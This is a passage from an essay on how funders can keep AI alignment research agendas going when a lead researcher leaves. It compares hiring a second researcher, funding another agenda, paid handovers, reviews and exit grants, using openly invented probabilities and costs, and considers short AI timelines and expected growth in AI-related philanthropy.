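For the same $300,000, the funder could pay the lead of another agenda for two years at $150,000 a year. If the money goes to a second researcher instead, the theorist's agenda has a 75.5% chance of still going after two years. This combines a 64% chance that she is still there with an 11.5% chance that she has left and he is able to continue. If the money goes to the other lead, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the two agendas still has its lead after two years, and the expected number of surviving agendas is 1.28. The comparison is slightly biased towards the other agenda, because two years of the second researcher would have cost only $200,000.

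The gap widens when the funder doesn't know which agendas are worthwhile. If each agenda has an independent 50% chance of being worthwhile, the chance of having at least one that is both alive and worthwhile is about 54% with two leads, compared with 38% with one lead and a second researcher. A second researcher protects only against a departure, while a second agenda gives some protection against both a departure and the first agenda being wrong.

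Some writers on science funding prefer spreading money for a different reason. In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, Gros (2012) used the history of life expectancy and weather forecasting to argue that measurable results grow much more slowly than the resources put in, and that funders should therefore support a range of small and medium-sized projects instead of a few large ones. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) also found diminishing returns from concentrated funding, in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. These findings apply only loosely to a group of one or two people, which is a small project by almost any standard.

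Two agendas can also share a weakness. If both assume that advanced AI will be built from neural networks like today's, or if both theorists would accept an offer from the same company, the probabilities above make funding the other lead look better than it is. The funder should choose a second agenda that could succeed where the first one fails.

Funding the other agenda is the better choice when the funder knows a capable lead who needs money, has little idea whether the theorist is right, and could find someone to restart her work from the papers. These conditions probably hold for most agendas in their first few years. Funding the second researcher is better when his ordinary work nearly justifies his salary, he is likely to stay longer than the theorist, and careful readers think her agenda is promising but would take a newcomer years to learn. Even then, a funder should prefer him only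 if the next-best available lead is clearly weaker than the theorist.

### A handover costs less

A paid handover is good value by the same calculation, although it saves fewer agendas. If the funder offers the theorist the $25,000 part-time handover described earlier, and in only 5% of departures this saves an agenda that would otherwise be abandoned, the cost is $500,000 per agenda saved. Her chance of leaving doesn't affect that figure, because the funder pays only if she leaves.

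The 5% is invented, like the other figures, but a handover would still cost less per agenda saved than the second researcher if it worked in only 2% of departures, even after counting the value of his research. At 5%, though, a handover would add only 2.4 percentage points of continuity over three years, about a fifth of what the second researcher adds. That is too little for a very valuable agenda, so the funder may want both.

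A review helps the funder avoid protecting the wrong agendas. Suppose the funder is considering second researchers for ten agendas, of which five deserve to continue. Protecting all ten would cost $3 million, or $4.8 million for each worthwhile agenda saved. Reviewing all ten would cost about $120,000, at the earlier rate of about $12,000 each. If the reviewers correctly judge four of the five good agendas and four of the five bad ones, the funder hires five people instead of ten, and the cost per worthwhile agenda saved falls to about $3.2 million. However, the reviewers' mistake about the fifth good agenda leaves it unprotected.

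A funder that decides to let an agenda end can still pay to wind it down properly. In a 2023 discussion under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, someone from FAR.AI credited Open Philanthropy with giving organisations exit grants when it stopped funding them. Paying the theorist for two months to write up her failed proofs would cost $25,000, the same as the handover, and the funder wouldn't need to have found a successor. Her notes would be most useful if ending the agenda turned out to be a mistake and someone wanted to restart it.

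### Short timelines

People with short timelines expect AI systems to match or surpass human researchers within a few years. If they are right, work that takes a decade may be finished too late to matter. This weakens the case for continuity more than the case for research in general, because a successor helps only after the lead has left.

In another invented example, the second researcher saves an agenda after three years, and it then produces ten more years of work. With a 5% chance each year that progress in AI makes the work useless, the expected benefit is 6.5 useful years. With a 20% chance, it is only 1.8. Funding another agenda's lead for two years would lose much less to this risk, because the work would happen immediately. Even with a 20% chance each year, the expected benefit would be 1.4 useful years out of 2.

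But short timelines also leave little time to start again. If a newcomer needs two years to recover what the theorist knew and only four years remain, half the remaining time is lost. Protection could therefore be worth a lot for an agenda that is a year or two from a usable result, and very little for one that needs fifteen more years under any lead. A funder who thinks timelines are short should ask what the agenda could deliver by a given date, and pay for enough overlap to reach that date rather than for a permanent deputy.

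The second researcher's ordinary work keeps more of its value, since it also happens now. This is another reason to hire someone whose research would be worth most of the salary anyway.

### More money than people

The calculations so far are in dollars, but money may soon be easier to find than researchers. EA Funds expects far more money to reach the field over the coming years, with a shortage of organisations that can use it and people who can found them. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. Only part of this would go to AI safety, though Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to focus on making the transition to advanced AI go well.

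A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought Ransohoff's estimate could be far too high or far too low. In earlier periods of concentrated wealth, even the wealthy gave about 1% to 1.5% a year, compared with roughly 10% in her estimate. Scaling her figures down in proportion would leave about $4 billion to $15 billion a year. Even a modest share of that would still be a great deal of money for a field the size of alignment to absorb.

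A wealthy funder could easily afford $2.4 million to save an agenda, but would need as much researcher time as any other funder. Three years of a second researcher's time gives a 12.5% chance of continuity, which comes to 24 researcher-years per agenda saved, before counting the research he does in those years. If only a few hundred people can do this work, the researcher time may matter more than the money.

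A shortage of people can be a reason for or against hiring the second researcher. If the funder can't find another lead, the money would otherwise go unspent, so it might as well hire him. But someone who could continue a difficult agenda alone could often start one of their own, and if that person spends three years as a deputy, the field may miss out on a new agenda. The decision depends on what the second researcher would do without the grant. If he would otherwise leave alignment, hiring him is a clear gain. If he has a promising idea of his own and wants to pursue it, the funder should probably pay for that instead.

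A handover looks even better when people are the scarce resource. It takes about two months of the theorist's working time in total. At the invented 5% success rate, that is 3.3 researcher-years per agenda saved. This excludes the successor's time, which is spent only after someone has chosen to do the work.

EA Funds also sees a plausible case for spending early, because organisations take time to build and Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately. It cites Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 support for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected more donors later. In alignment, this argument favours funding new agendas and new leads over deputies for existing agendas, since a larger field would also have more people able to take over when a lead leaves.

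A shortage of people and projects to fund can quickly become a shortage of money. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reports that this happened within a month or two in 2023, after years in which grantmakers had found too few good candidates. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money that summer fits its account. A funder that has money now and fears another shortage could give the host $125,000 in advance, $25,000 for a handover and $100,000 for a year of the second researcher's salary, and ask for it back if nobody needs it.
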